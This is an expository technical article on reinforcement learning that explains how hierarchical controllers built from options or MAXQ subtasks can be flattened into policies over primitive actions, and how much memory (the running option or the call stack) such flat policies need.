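# Compiling hierarchical reinforcement-learning policies into flat policies over primitive actions

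## What a hierarchical controller is, and what it means to flatten one

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act from rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent makes decisions at more than one level. An upper level picks a subtask, such as reaching a door, and a controller for that subtask then picks the actions, often for many steps in a row. Researchers build such hierarchies mainly to make learning easier. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists better exploration, easier identification of the decisions that led to an outcome, and skills that carry over from one task to another as benefits.

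Those benefits apply during learning. Once the controller is finished, a single rule that picks one action at every tick might do just as well. Flattening a hierarchical controller means constructing such a rule from it. Whether this succeeds depends on how much memory the rule may have and how closely it must match the original.

### Markov decision processes and return

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each action takes one time step. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning call these actions primitive to distinguish them from longer courses of action.

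The agent's score is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it arrives on the first step and for 8.1 if it arrives on the third. Since both the environment and the agent may behave randomly, we compare expected returns. In tasks that are sure to end, $\gamma$ can be 1, and then delay alone doesn't reduce how much a reward counts.

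### Policies in order of memory

A policy is a rule for picking actions. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) defines it as any function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the function computes those probabilities. Two policies are the same for every practical purpose if they give the same probabilities after every history that can occur. Otherwise, an observer could in principle tell them apart.

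A policy of this general sort is history-dependent. Most of the theory deals with the much simpler Markov, or memoryless, policy, whose action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ depend only on the current state. A finite-state controller lies between the two. It has an internal memory with finitely many possible values, and at each step it reads the state and the memory, picks an action, and updates the memory. A finite-state controller with only one possible memory value is a Markov policy.

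A toy environment from Laroche and colleagues separates Markov policies from finite-state controllers. It has one state and two actions, *loop*, which returns to the same state, and *stop*, which ends the episode. No Markov policy can be made to loop twice and then stop, because the state is the same at every visit and so the probability of stopping is too. A finite-state controller can produce this behaviour by using a three-valued counter.

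Some behaviour cannot be produced even with finite memory. If *stop* also leads back to the state, a policy can alternate between the two actions in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. A deterministic controller with finite memory cannot produce this sequence, because in a one-state environment its actions must eventually repeat in a cycle, and the blocks keep getting longer. Random choices inside the controller do not help, because the sequence is fixed.

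### How a subtask keeps control

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who decides to go to a distant city, then chooses whether to fly or drive, and then whether to take a taxi or arrange a ride. To call a taxi, the traveller finds the telephone, lifts the receiver and dials each digit. During these steps, the traveller does not reconsider whether to make the trip or whether a friend might drive instead. The subtask "call a taxi" keeps control until its own ending condition holds, for example because the taxi is on its way or nobody answers. This is call-and-return execution, and it works like a subroutine in a computer program.

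At the upper level, the whole telephone call is a single decision that takes some time to carry out. If we consider only the moments when the upper level chooses a subtask, the state at the next choice, the time until then and the reward along the way have probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen subtask. The process is therefore Markov from choice to choice, but the number of steps between choices varies, which makes it a *semi-Markov* decision process (SMDP). Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP, together with any fixed set of options (their term for subtask controllers) that always run to termination, forms an SMDP.

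The mathematics changes in one place. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, replaces the transition probability of the MDP with a joint probability $P(s',N\mid s,o)$ that subtask $o$, started in state $s$, ends in state $s'$ after $N$ steps. If $\mu(o\mid s)$ is the probability that the upper level picks $o$ in $s$, and $R(s,o)$ is the expected discounted reward while $o$ runs, the expected return from $s$ satisfies

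$$V^{\mu}(s)=\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid s)\Big(R(s,o)+\sum_{s',N}P(s',N\mid s,o)\,\gamma^{N}\,V^{\mu}(s')\Big).$$

The factor $\gamma^N$ accounts for a subtask's duration $N$, and replacing $N$ with its average changes the result. Suppose a subtask costs 1 per step and lasts either 2 or 4 steps with equal probability, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its discounted cost is 1.9 for 2 steps and 3.439 for 4, or about 2.67 on average. Later costs are weighted by $\gamma^N$, which averages $(0.81 + 0.6561)/2 \approx 0.733$. A subtask that always lasted 3 steps would have a cost of 2.71 and a weight of 0.729. The gap is small here, but it grows with the spread of durations. It disappears when $\gamma = 1$, where the total cost is a plain sum.

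The SMDP view doesn't describe what happens between choices, which is where flattening gets difficult. When the traveller has lifted the receiver but not yet dialled, the state is the same whether the running subtask is "call a taxi" or "ring a friend for a lift", but the next digit differs. A rule that uses only the present state therefore cannot choose the right digit in both cases.

### Options, MAXQ and feudal systems

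Much of the classical work uses one of three formalisms. In the framework of Sutton and colleagues, an *option* is a subtask controller with a set of states in which it may start, its own policy, and a condition for ending. A *policy over options* picks the next option when the running one ends, and a primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step.

In Dietterich's MAXQ system, a programmer supplies a graph of subtasks that can call one another with parameters, like procedures in a program. Each subtask runs until it reaches one of its terminal states. The *call stack* is the list of unfinished calls.

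In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton describe a chain of managers and sub-managers. Each manager sets a task for the level below and rewards it for carrying out that task, whether or not this serves the manager's own superior. Only the lowest level acts on the environment. Each sub-manager bases its choices on a state that includes the task it was given.

In all three, the next primitive action depends on both the environment's state and information that state does not contain (the running option, the call stack or the current goal).

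### Flattening

A *flat policy* outputs a primitive action at every step and may or may not use memory. Flattening, or compiling, means constructing a flat policy from a hierarchical one while preserving some stated property. Sutton and colleagues already use this idea. They write flat($\mu$) for the flat policy that a policy over options $\mu$ determines, and they define the value of $\mu$ as the value of flat($\mu$). They warn that flat($\mu$) is unlikely to be Markov if any option lasts more than one step, even when $\mu$ and the options are each Markov.

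More recent work also uses "flattening" for a kind of training. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) describes training a single flat policy to reach goals without the added complexity of a hierarchy. This is less strict than compiling, because the flat policy can reach the same goals through different actions.

A policy is flat if it outputs a primitive action at each step, whatever its internal structure. Flattening removes the levels from the controller's interface, but the flat policy may well keep the information they carried, such as the name of the running option, in its memory. Klissarov and colleagues observe that a single undivided neural network can also encode options or goals implicitly in its parameters, and they conclude that hierarchy lies in the learning algorithm and not in the architecture.

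### Three things a flat policy may preserve

The most demanding standard is *trajectory equivalence*. Two policies are trajectory-equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution over sequences of states and primitive actions. For a flat policy $\pi$ the probability of the sequence $s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T,a_T$ is

$$p_0(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid h_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t),$$

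where $h_t$ is the history up to and including $s_t$. For a hierarchical controller one computes the same distribution and drops the names of the subtasks. Someone who watched only the states and actions could never tell two trajectory-equivalent policies apart, however long they watched.

*Occupancy equivalence* asks for less. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that each state-action pair occurs:

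$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

Two policies are occupancy-equivalent if these numbers agree for every pair. The measure keeps the totals and throws away the order of events.

The third standard concerns only the score: the flat policy must have an expected return *at least as high* as that of the original.

Trajectory equivalence implies occupancy equivalence. The probability of finding a given pair at time $t$ is a sum over trajectories, so the distribution over trajectories fixes every term of $d^{\pi}$, a dependence that *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) reads off directly from the definition. Occupancy equivalence in turn implies equal return, because the expected return is

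$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and the policy enters this formula only through $d^{\pi}$. As Laroche and colleagues prove, the same holds for infinite state and action spaces, with an integral for the sum, whenever the return exists. Occupancy-equivalent policies therefore score the same under *every* reward function on state-action pairs, including ones that nobody had in mind when building the controller.

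Neither converse holds, and the loop-and-stop environment provides a counterexample to both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that loops twice and then stops has an occupancy of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for *loop* and $0.81$ for *stop*, or 2.71 in all. A Markov policy that loops with probability $1.9/2.71 \approx 0.701$ at every visit has the same occupancy for *loop*, $0.701/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.701) \approx 1.9$, and for *stop*, 0.81. The two policies are therefore occupancy-equivalent, but every episode of the original lasts exactly three steps, while under the Markov policy only about 15% do, some 30% stop at once, and more than a third run longer than three steps. The Markov policy is unsuitable for a task that needs exactly two loops, and no reward on state-action pairs could express that requirement.

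The match also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, this Markov policy loops 2.35 times on average, while the original loops twice. Matching the original would then require a looping probability of exactly two thirds. Trajectory equivalence does not depend on the discount factor, because $\gamma$ does not appear in the trajectory distribution.

Such an example requires at least one of the policies to have memory. The occupancy measure of a Markov policy determines its action probabilities, since $\pi(a\mid s)=d^{\pi}(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d^{\pi}(s,a')$ in every state that the policy visits. Two Markov policies with the same occupancy measure therefore choose actions with the same probabilities in those states, and their trajectories have the same distribution. Hierarchical controllers typically have memory, so one can match another policy's occupancy measure and still behave differently.

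For the other converse, suppose $\gamma$ is still $0.9$, but *loop* gives a reward of 1 and *stop* gives 10. Stopping at once returns 10. Looping twice and then stopping returns $1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10$. Looping forever returns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. All policies in this environment have the same expected return, although their discounted occupancies of *loop* range from 0 to 10. If the reward for *stop* drops to 0, the three returns become 0, 1.9 and 10. Policies with equal returns under one reward function can therefore have different returns under another.

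The third standard, "at least as high", is weaker again because it lets the flat policy improve on the original. Sutton and colleagues built a gridworld of four rooms with eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallway exits. When they placed the goal in the middle of a room, planning with these options alone could never completely solve the task, because every option leads to a hallway and the agent could reach the goal only by chance. A flat policy that walks straight to the goal easily meets the third standard, even though it barely resembles the hierarchical controller.

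### Three versions of the claim that hierarchy is eliminable

Sutton and colleagues remark that one can ultimately do "just as well with primitive actions" as with options. Their remark is about return, but it is easy to read more into it, and people often say that hierarchy adds nothing in principle. There are three separate claims to distinguish.

The *behaviour claim* is that every hierarchical controller has a trajectory-equivalent flat policy. If the flat policy may depend on the whole history, this is true almost by definition, because after each history it can give each action the same probability as the hierarchical controller would. For Markov policies the claim is false in general, as the example of the traveller with the lifted receiver shows. The substantive question is how little memory a flat policy can have and still reproduce the behaviour exactly.

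The *occupancy claim* is that every hierarchical controller has an occupancy-equivalent flat policy. The interesting version of the claim requires the flat policy to be Markov, and Laroche and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever $\gamma < 1$. The loop-and-stop example is an instance of their construction.

The *return claim* is that for every hierarchical controller, some flat policy has at least as high an expected return. In a finite, discounted MDP that the agent observes in full, this follows from the classical result that some optimal policy is Markov and uses only primitive actions. Klissarov and colleagues present this result and also note that a fixed set of options may exclude the optimal behaviour altogether. But the optimal policy doesn't depend on the controller, and anyone who can compute it from scratch can solve the task without a hierarchy. The return claim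 is therefore about compiling only if the controller supplies the flat policy or at least makes it easier to find. The claim also depends on full observation, because a memoryless policy with access to only part of the state may do worse than a hierarchical controller that has access to the same part and tracks which subtask it is in.

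## Why flattened options must remember which option is running

A flat policy for the traveller who has picked up the phone needs some record of the purpose of the call. For controllers built from options, the name of the running option is usually enough, and storing it takes only a few bits.

### Options and call-and-return execution

Sutton and colleagues define an option $o$ as a triple $(I_o,\pi_o,\beta_o)$. The initiation set $I_o$ contains the states in which the option may start. The internal policy $\pi_o(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on arriving in state $s$. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever a door is present, its policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and it ends when the door is open.

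An option of this form is a *Markov option* because its actions and termination depend only on the current state, not on how long it has been running.

In call-and-return execution, when no option is running in state $s$, the policy over options picks option $o$ with probability $\mu(o\mid s)$, which is zero unless $s$ belongs to $I_o$. The option draws a primitive action from $\pi_o(\cdot\mid s)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. There the option ends with probability $\beta_o(s')$. If it doesn't end, it draws the next action from $\pi_o(\cdot\mid s')$, regardless of $\mu$. If it ends, $\mu$ picks an option for $s'$, possibly the same one.

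The termination condition applies only on arrival, so every option lasts at least one step. The initiation sets affect behaviour only through $\mu$, so a flat policy that uses $\mu$ doesn't need to check them separately.

An observer who sees only the states and primitive actions of this process sees the flat policy flat($\mu$). Sutton and colleagues use a robot's options for picking up and putting down an object to explain why this policy is unlikely to be Markov. Both options can pass through the same intermediate state, say with the gripper closed around the object just above the table, but one then raises the arm and the other lowers it. The action of flat($\mu$) therefore depends on which option is running, which in turn depends on what happened earlier. Sutton and colleagues call such policies semi-Markov because this dependence reaches back only to when $\mu$ took control.

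### A shuttle with three cells

The smallest example has three cells in a row, A, M and B, and two primitive actions, *left* and *right*, which move a shuttle one cell. The option "to B" moves right until it reaches B, and the option "to A" moves left until it reaches A. The policy over options picks "to B" in A and "to A" in B. The shuttle starts in A, so it travels A, M, B, M, A, M, B and so on forever.

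A Markov policy has a single probability $p$ of moving right in M. Copying the outward trip requires $p=1$ and copying the return trip requires $p=0$, so no value of $p$ works for both. The chance of copying one round trip is $p(1-p)$, at most 1/4, so the chance of copying ten in a row is at most $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million.

One bit of memory is enough. It records which option is running:

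| Memory | Cell | Action | Next cell | Memory after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to B | A | right | M | to B |
| to B | M | right | B | to A |
| to A | B | left | M | to A |
| to A | M | left | A | to B |

The two rows for M have the same cell but opposite actions. A controller that stored the last end cell it had visited, instead of the option's label, would behave the same way, because "last visited A" and "running *to B*" always occur together here.

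### The construction

The same idea works for any set of Markov options and any Markov policy over them. The flat controller's memory holds the name of one option.

1. In the starting state $s_0$, draw an option from $\mu(\cdot\mid s_0)$ and store it.
2. In state $s$ with option $o$ in memory, draw a primitive action from $\pi_o(\cdot\mid s)$ and execute it.
3. On arrival in $s'$, keep $o$ in memory with probability $1-\beta_o(s')$. Otherwise, replace it with a fresh draw from $\mu(\cdot\mid s')$. Return to step 2.

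The probability that the memory holds $o'$ after step 3 is

$$\kappa(o'\mid s',o)=\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,\mathbf 1[o'=o]+\beta_o(s')\,\mu(o'\mid s'),$$

where $\mathbf 1[o'=o]$ is 1 if the two options are the same and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to end up with the same option, since the old one may continue or it may end and $\mu$ may pick it again. Suppose that both shuttle options now end in M with probability 0.2, and that $\mu$ picks between them there with equal probability. A shuttle that arrives in M from A keeps "to B" with probability $0.8+0.2\times 0.5=0.9$ and switches to "to A" with probability 0.1. It therefore moves right with probability 0.9, while a shuttle that arrives from B moves right with probability 0.1. The behaviour is now random, but it still depends on more than the cell.

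This construction changes very little. It keeps $\pi_o$, $\beta_o$ and $\mu$, and someone who read the memory could recover the hierarchy's decisions at every step. It replaces the nested control, in which an upper level calls a subroutine and waits for it to return, with a single rule that runs once per time step and has one stored value.

### Proof that the behaviour is the same

Let $x_t=(s_0,o_0,a_0,s_1,o_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,o_t)$ be the record of states, option labels and actions up to time $t$. The label $o_t$ is the running option in the hierarchical controller and the content of the memory in the flat controller. The proof shows that every record $x_t$ has the same probability under both controllers, and then removes the labels.

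At time 0 the claim holds, because both controllers give $x_0$ the probability $p_0(s_0)\,\mu(o_0\mid s_0)$. Suppose that it holds at time $t$. Under the hierarchical controller, the running option picks the action, the environment moves, and the option continues or gives way to another. The record therefore grows by one step with probability

$$\pi_{o_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\kappa(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},o_t).$$

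Steps 2 and 3 of the construction give the same product. If each record up to time $t$ has the same probability under both controllers, so does each record up to time $t+1$, and by induction the claim holds at all times. Summing over the option labels then gives each sequence of states and primitive actions the same probability under both controllers, which is trajectory equivalence.

The argument doesn't use the reward function, and the transition probabilities appear as the same factor on both sides. The flat controller therefore still matches the original if the reward changes or both controllers move to an environment with different dynamics. It also matches if the options and $\mu$ depend on an incomplete observation of the state, because the flat controller can use that observation in place of $s$ in all three steps.

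The argument requires the product to depend on the past only through $s_t$ and $o_t$. An option with an internal clock breaks this condition, so the memory must also store the clock's value.

### The running option as part of the state

The environment state and the running option together form the state of a Markov process, and several methods for learning options depend on this. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) calls the set of these pairs the augmented state space and notes that it restores the Markov property, which the process lacks at the flat level of states and actions. In the notation used here, a pair $(s,o)$ and an action $a$ lead to the pair $(s',o')$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)\,\kappa(o'\mid s',o)$.

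Harb and colleagues use the augmented state to penalize the agent for changing options. Because choosing a new option takes computation, they apply a penalty $\eta$ whenever an option ends. If an option continues with constant probability $c$ at each step, its expected discounted duration is $1/(1-\gamma c)$, and the average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma c)\,\eta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, this is about $0.11\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for an option that always ends after one step. A reward defined only on environment states and primitive actions can't express this penalty, because two controllers with identical trajectories may end their options at different rates. On the augmented state, the penalty is part of an ordinary reward function, and standard theory applies.

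*DAC* (Zhang and Whiteson, 2019) splits the same process into two Markov decision processes. In the high-level process, the state is the previous option together with the current environment state, the action is the choice of the option to run next, and the policy is $\kappa$. The previous option is initially set to an artificial "no option yet" label so that $\mu$ makes the first choice. In the low-level process, the state is the environment state together with the option now running, the actions are primitive, and the policy is $\pi_o(a\mid s)$. Zhang and Whiteson prove that each trajectory of the hierarchical controller corresponds to exactly one trajectory in each process, with the same probability and return.

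Their result for the low-level process is essentially the induction above with the option labels kept. They treat the label update as part of the environment, whereas the flat controller updates the label in its own memory, but the probabilities are the same.

Zhang and Whiteson wanted to formulate options so that any algorithm for training ordinary policies could also train them. Their method, the Double Actor-Critic, trains the high-level and low-level policies on the same experience. Each level affects the other, since a change in the options' internal policies alters the dynamics of the high-level process, and a change in $\mu$ or the termination conditions alters those of the low-level one. They say that in theory one should train the two in turn on separate samples, but they reuse the samples for efficiency.

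Combined with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, and given four options, the method performed about as well as PPO without options on three of four simulated robot tasks and much better on the fourth, a swimming task. The researchers had expected options to make little difference within a single task. The advantage was clearer when the task changed halfway through training. In three of six pairs of tasks, the method beat every alternative by a large margin, and in the other three it was among the best. These results are about how fast agents learn, so they don't show whether a finished controller can work without its option labels.

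As training went on in these experiments, the running option became more likely to end at each step, but the agent kept picking the same option again. This need not change the agent's behaviour, because if $\mu$ is certain to pick $o$ in $s'$, then $\kappa(o\mid s',o)=1$ whatever the value of $\beta_o(s')$. Two hierarchical controllers can therefore end their options at different times and still compile to the same flat policy.

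Zhang and Whiteson also compare call-and-return execution to polling, since $\kappa$ in effect chooses an option at every step. But $\kappa$ takes the running option as an input. A controller that chose without that input would generally behave differently, and in M it would have no record of the shuttle's destination.

### More than two levels

Options can also pick other options. *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) extends the framework to $N$ levels. The top policy picks an option $o^1$ from the state alone, the next picks $o^2$ given the state and $o^1$, and so on down to the lowest policy, which picks a primitive action given the state and all $N-1$ active options. An option can end only if every option below it has just ended.

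The flat controller's memory now holds the whole list $(o^1,\dots,o^{N-1})$, and its update follows the order in which options end. With three levels, the controller stores two active options. On arrival in $s'$, the lower one ends with probability, say, 0.5. If it continues, the memory doesn't change. If it ends, the controller tests whether the upper one ends too, say with probability 0.2. So the controller keeps both options with probability 0.5, redraws only the lower one with probability $0.5\times 0.8=0.4$, and redraws both, starting from the top, with probability 0.1. The same induction works once $o$ stands for the whole list and $\kappa$ for this longer update. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define a similar extended state for hierarchies of any depth, in which the label is the task that currently has the authority to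 decide.

Riemer and colleagues trained each agent on 21 Atari games. An agent with two levels and 16 options earned an average clipped reward of 10.56 per episode, and one with three levels and three options at each branch earned 13.12. The three-level agent scored higher with fewer possible labels, since it can have only $3\times 3=9$ combinations of active options. An agent without options earned 8.43, but its network included a recurrent layer that carried information from step to step. The comparison therefore shows that the hierarchy helped learning, but not that a memoryless policy would have scored lower.

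### How much memory the flat policy needs

Remembering which of $K$ Markov options is running takes at most $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up. The shuttle needs one bit, and the 16-option Atari agent would need four. With several levels, the logarithms add, so nine combinations take about 3.2 bits, or four when rounded up.

This is an upper limit because the state often rules out most of the options. In the four-room gridworld of Sutton and colleagues, identifying one of the eight options would take three bits. But only two of them can be running in any one room, so given the state, one bit is enough to identify the running option.

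Published counts of a controller's memory values, called nodes, also depend on whether the controller can use the current observation when it chooses an action. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) lets the controller draw its action based on both the node and the current observation. Under this definition, the flattened option controller has one node per option. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which the node alone determines the action probabilities, so a flattened controller may need a node for every pair of state and option.

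An option that times out after $H$ steps can't be Markov, because its termination depends on how long it has been running. Its flat version must store the elapsed time as well as the option's name. Two options with a limit of 100 steps each have 200 combinations of name and elapsed time, which take eight bits to store. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a constant termination probability of $1/H$ gives the same expected duration and keeps the option Markov. The flat policy then doesn't need to store the elapsed time, but the option behaves differently. With $H=10$, only about 4% of runs last exactly ten steps, and about 35% last longer.

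A single option can also depend on its internal history. Sutton and colleagues define the composition of two options as running one to its end and then the other, and they note that the result is generally not Markov even if both parts are. If we compose "to B" and "to A" into one round-trip option, the shuttle has only one option and needs no bits to record which option is running. But the right action in M still depends on whether the shuttle is on its way out or back, so the bit that used to identify the option must now be stored inside it.

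If each option $o$ has $n_o$ possible internal memory values, the flat controller needs at most $\log_2\sum_o n_o$ bits of memory. This bound may be infinite, because an option that alternates between two actions in ever longer blocks, like the policy in the loop-and-stop environment, needs unlimited memory.

Storing the option also makes possible behavior that ordinary options can't produce. Steckelmacher and colleagues consider a task in which the agent must output A, B, A, B and so on while its observation never changes. A finite-state controller with two nodes can do this. Ordinary Markov options can't, because the policy over options doesn't depend on which option has just ended. It would always have to pick "output B" after "output A" and "output A" after "output B", given the same observation both times. Flattened option controllers are thus a proper subset of finite-state controllers.

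Steckelmacher and colleagues remedy this by letting an option's initiation set depend on the option that ran before it. They prove that such options can represent every finite-state controller. This dependence requires no extra memory in the flattened system. When an option ends, its name is still in memory, so the controller can use it to restrict which options it samples from next before overwriting the name.

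### When no memory is necessary

If every option ends after one step, the stored name never influences a later action. The flat policy is then the Markov policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \mu(o\mid s)\,\pi_o(a\mid s).$$

This covers primitive actions and also options that choose among several actions at random and then end.

A flat policy can replace longer options without remembering which one is running if, in each state, all the options that could be running there give the same probabilities to the primitive actions. The options may still end in different places, and two options may disagree in a state that one of them never reaches. Suppose that the shuttle runs on a circular track where both options always move clockwise. The shuttle then moves the same way in every shared cell, whether it is going to A or B, so "move clockwise" is an exact Markov copy.

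The third possibility is that the state reveals which option is running, so each state has only one candidate. Suppose the shuttle carries parcels from A to B, and the environment loads a parcel whenever the shuttle arrives in A and unloads it in B. We start the shuttle loaded in A and add a "carrying a parcel" variable to the state. In M, the shuttle moves right if it is loaded and left if it is empty. This policy is Markov and reproduces the behaviour exactly, because the new variable records the bit that the controller previously had to store. It works only while the variable matches the running option. If the parcel fell off between A and M, the original controller would continue to B empty, while the Markov policy would turn back to A.

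*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds this condition into the options. It divides the states into blocks and uses options that can start anywhere in a block and end on leaving it. With one option per block, the current state determines the block and therefore the running option, so a policy over these options translates directly into a policy over states and primitive actions. The thesis contrasts this with general options, where either of two could be running in the same state. The restriction to one option per block is necessary because a controller that chose at random between two options on entering a block would have to remember its choice until it left.

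*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) uses a variant with one option for each *pair* of blocks, the one the agent has just left and the one it has entered. It describes such a set of options as fully treatable as a policy for the original MDP. This is right if a policy may depend on the history, but the policy need not be Markov. If each cell of the original shuttle is its own block, the option for entering M from A moves right and the option for entering M from B moves left. The state M still doesn't determine the action, so the controller must remember the previous block.

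A flat policy can be Markov even when none of these conditions holds. For example, a controller might toss a coin at the front door to choose between two options, "go to the left-hand room" and "go to the right-hand room", which follow the same corridor and separate only at its end. The options last many steps, they choose different actions at the end of the corridor, and the state does not reveal which one is running. However, the earlier states and actions do not reveal it either, so a Markov policy that walks to the end of the corridor and tosses the coin there produces the same distribution over trajectories. Memory is necessary only where the history gives more information about the next action than the current state does.

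## Why flattened MAXQ policies must carry the call stack, and how large they become

A MAXQ subtask can call another subtask, which can call a third. When a subtask ends, control returns to its caller, so a flat controller that stored only the current subtask could not determine which one to resume. It must store the whole call stack, including each subtask's parameters. The number of possible stacks largely determines the size of the flat controller.

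### Subtasks, the task graph and hierarchical policies

Dietterich defines a subtask by a termination predicate, a set of actions and a pseudo-reward. The termination predicate divides the environment's states into active states, where the subtask can run, and terminal states, where it ends. The actions can be primitive actions or calls to other subtasks. The pseudo-reward specifies how desirable each terminal state is and is used only during learning, so a flattened controller does not need it.

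A hierarchical policy contains one policy for each subtask. Given the current state and the subtask's parameters, that policy returns either a primitive action or a call to another subtask with parameter values for that call. Each setting of the parameters counts as a separate subtask. In the options framework, a MAXQ subtask is a deterministic option that ends with probability 0 in its active states and 1 in its terminal states. The task graph is acyclic and has an arrow from each subtask to everything it can call.

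In Dietterich's main example, the Taxi task, a taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares, R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of these squares and wants to go to one of them. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. The reward is −1 for each action, −10 for an illegal pickup or putdown, and +20 for a delivery. The 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger positions (the marked squares and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations make 500 states.

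The hierarchy for this task has four kinds of subtask:

- Root, the whole task, calls Get and Put.
- Get calls Navigate(*t*) with *t* set to the passenger's location, or executes *pickup*. It ends when the passenger is in the taxi.
- Put calls Navigate(*t*) with *t* set to the destination, or executes *putdown*. It ends when the passenger has left the taxi.
- Navigate(*t*) executes the four moves and ends when the taxi reaches *t*.

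### Running the hierarchy with a stack

The call stack at first contains only Root. At each time step, the execution procedure does the following:

1. If the top entry is a subtask, apply that subtask's policy to the current state and push the result. Repeat until a primitive action is on top.
2. Pop the primitive action and execute it.
3. In the new state, pop the top subtask if it has ended. Repeat until the top subtask is still active.

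Suppose that the taxi is one square south of R, where a passenger is waiting to go to B. The trip takes ten actions:

| Step | Stack before | Calls pushed | Action | Stack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Get, Navigate(R) | north | Root, Get |
| 2 | Root, Get | none | pickup | Root |
| 3 | Root | Put, Navigate(B) | first move towards B | Root, Put, Navigate(B) |
| 4–8 | Root, Put, Navigate(B) | none | five more moves | Root, Put, Navigate(B) |
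| 9 | Root, Put, Navigate(B) | none | last move, into B | Root, Put |
| 10 | Root, Put | none | putdown | empty |

The procedure in effect maps the current state and stack to a primitive action. Dietterich concludes that the extra information in the stack makes the hierarchical policy "non-Markovian with respect to the original MDP". For the same reason, a complete value function for the policy must in general assign a value to every combination of state and stack.

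The three steps describe a flat controller whose memory is the stack. It outputs one primitive action per time step, and its next stack depends only on the old stack, the old state and the new state. The induction that proved trajectory equivalence for options therefore works here with the whole stack in place of the option's name, even when the subtask policies are stochastic.

Step 3 tests only the top entry of the stack, so if Get reached a terminal state while Navigate was still active above it, Navigate would continue. For one of his experiments, Dietterich instead let every subtask inherit the termination conditions of its ancestors, so that when a caller terminates, everything it has called terminates too. A flattened policy must follow the same rule as the original, because the two rules can produce different trajectories from the same stack.

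### When the state reveals the stack

Between actions, the Taxi stack can take eleven forms before the episode ends: Root alone, Root with Get or Put, or either of those two stacks with Navigate and one of its four targets. These fit into four bits, but in the basic task a sensible hierarchical policy needs none of those bits.

While the passenger is waiting, Put has nothing to do, so Root must call Get. Once the passenger is in the taxi, Get has ended and Root must call Put. The target of Navigate follows from the passenger's location in one case and from the destination in the other. The flat policy is therefore Markov:

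- If the passenger is waiting elsewhere, take the move that Navigate would take towards the passenger.
- If the passenger is waiting at the taxi's square, pick the passenger up.
- If the passenger is in the taxi and the destination is elsewhere, take the move that Navigate would take towards the destination.
- If the taxi is at the destination with the passenger inside, put the passenger down.

A policy that is not sensible may have no exact Markov copy. Suppose that Get mistakenly chooses *pickup* in one square when the passenger is elsewhere. A taxi that starts in that square repeats the illegal action forever. A taxi that passes through the square is already running Navigate, which does not use Get's policy, so it drives on. The two taxis act differently in the same state, which no Markov policy can reproduce.

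A small change to the task has the same effect even when every subtask is sensible. In Dietterich's experiments, the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi had picked them up and moved one square away. Suppose the passenger first asks for B and then switches to G. Put has already called Navigate(B), and the parameter on the stack stays B after the switch, so the taxi drives to B before Navigate ends and Put calls Navigate(G). Another taxi in the same square, whose passenger wanted G all along, drives straight to G.

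A trajectory-equivalent flat policy must reproduce the detour, so it must remember the target of the current drive. There are four targets, so this takes two bits, and the state supplies the rest of the stack. Dietterich chose this variant because its optimal policy is not hierarchical. In his experiments, ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every pair of state and primitive action, eventually did better than the best hierarchical policy.

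### The taxi with a fuel tank

Dietterich also describes a taxi that burns one unit of fuel per square. If it runs out before the delivery, it loses 20 points and the episode ends. Root gets a third subtask, Refuel, which calls Navigate with the filling station as its target and then fills the tank.

Suppose that Root calls Get if the tank holds at least 8 units and Refuel otherwise. A passenger is waiting four squares to the east, and the filling station is to the west. A taxi that starts with 8 units calls Get and moves one square east, which leaves it with 7. Get is still running, so the taxi keeps going east and reaches the passenger with 4 units left. A second taxi starts where the first was after one move, also with 7 units and the same passenger. Its Root calls Refuel, so it drives west.

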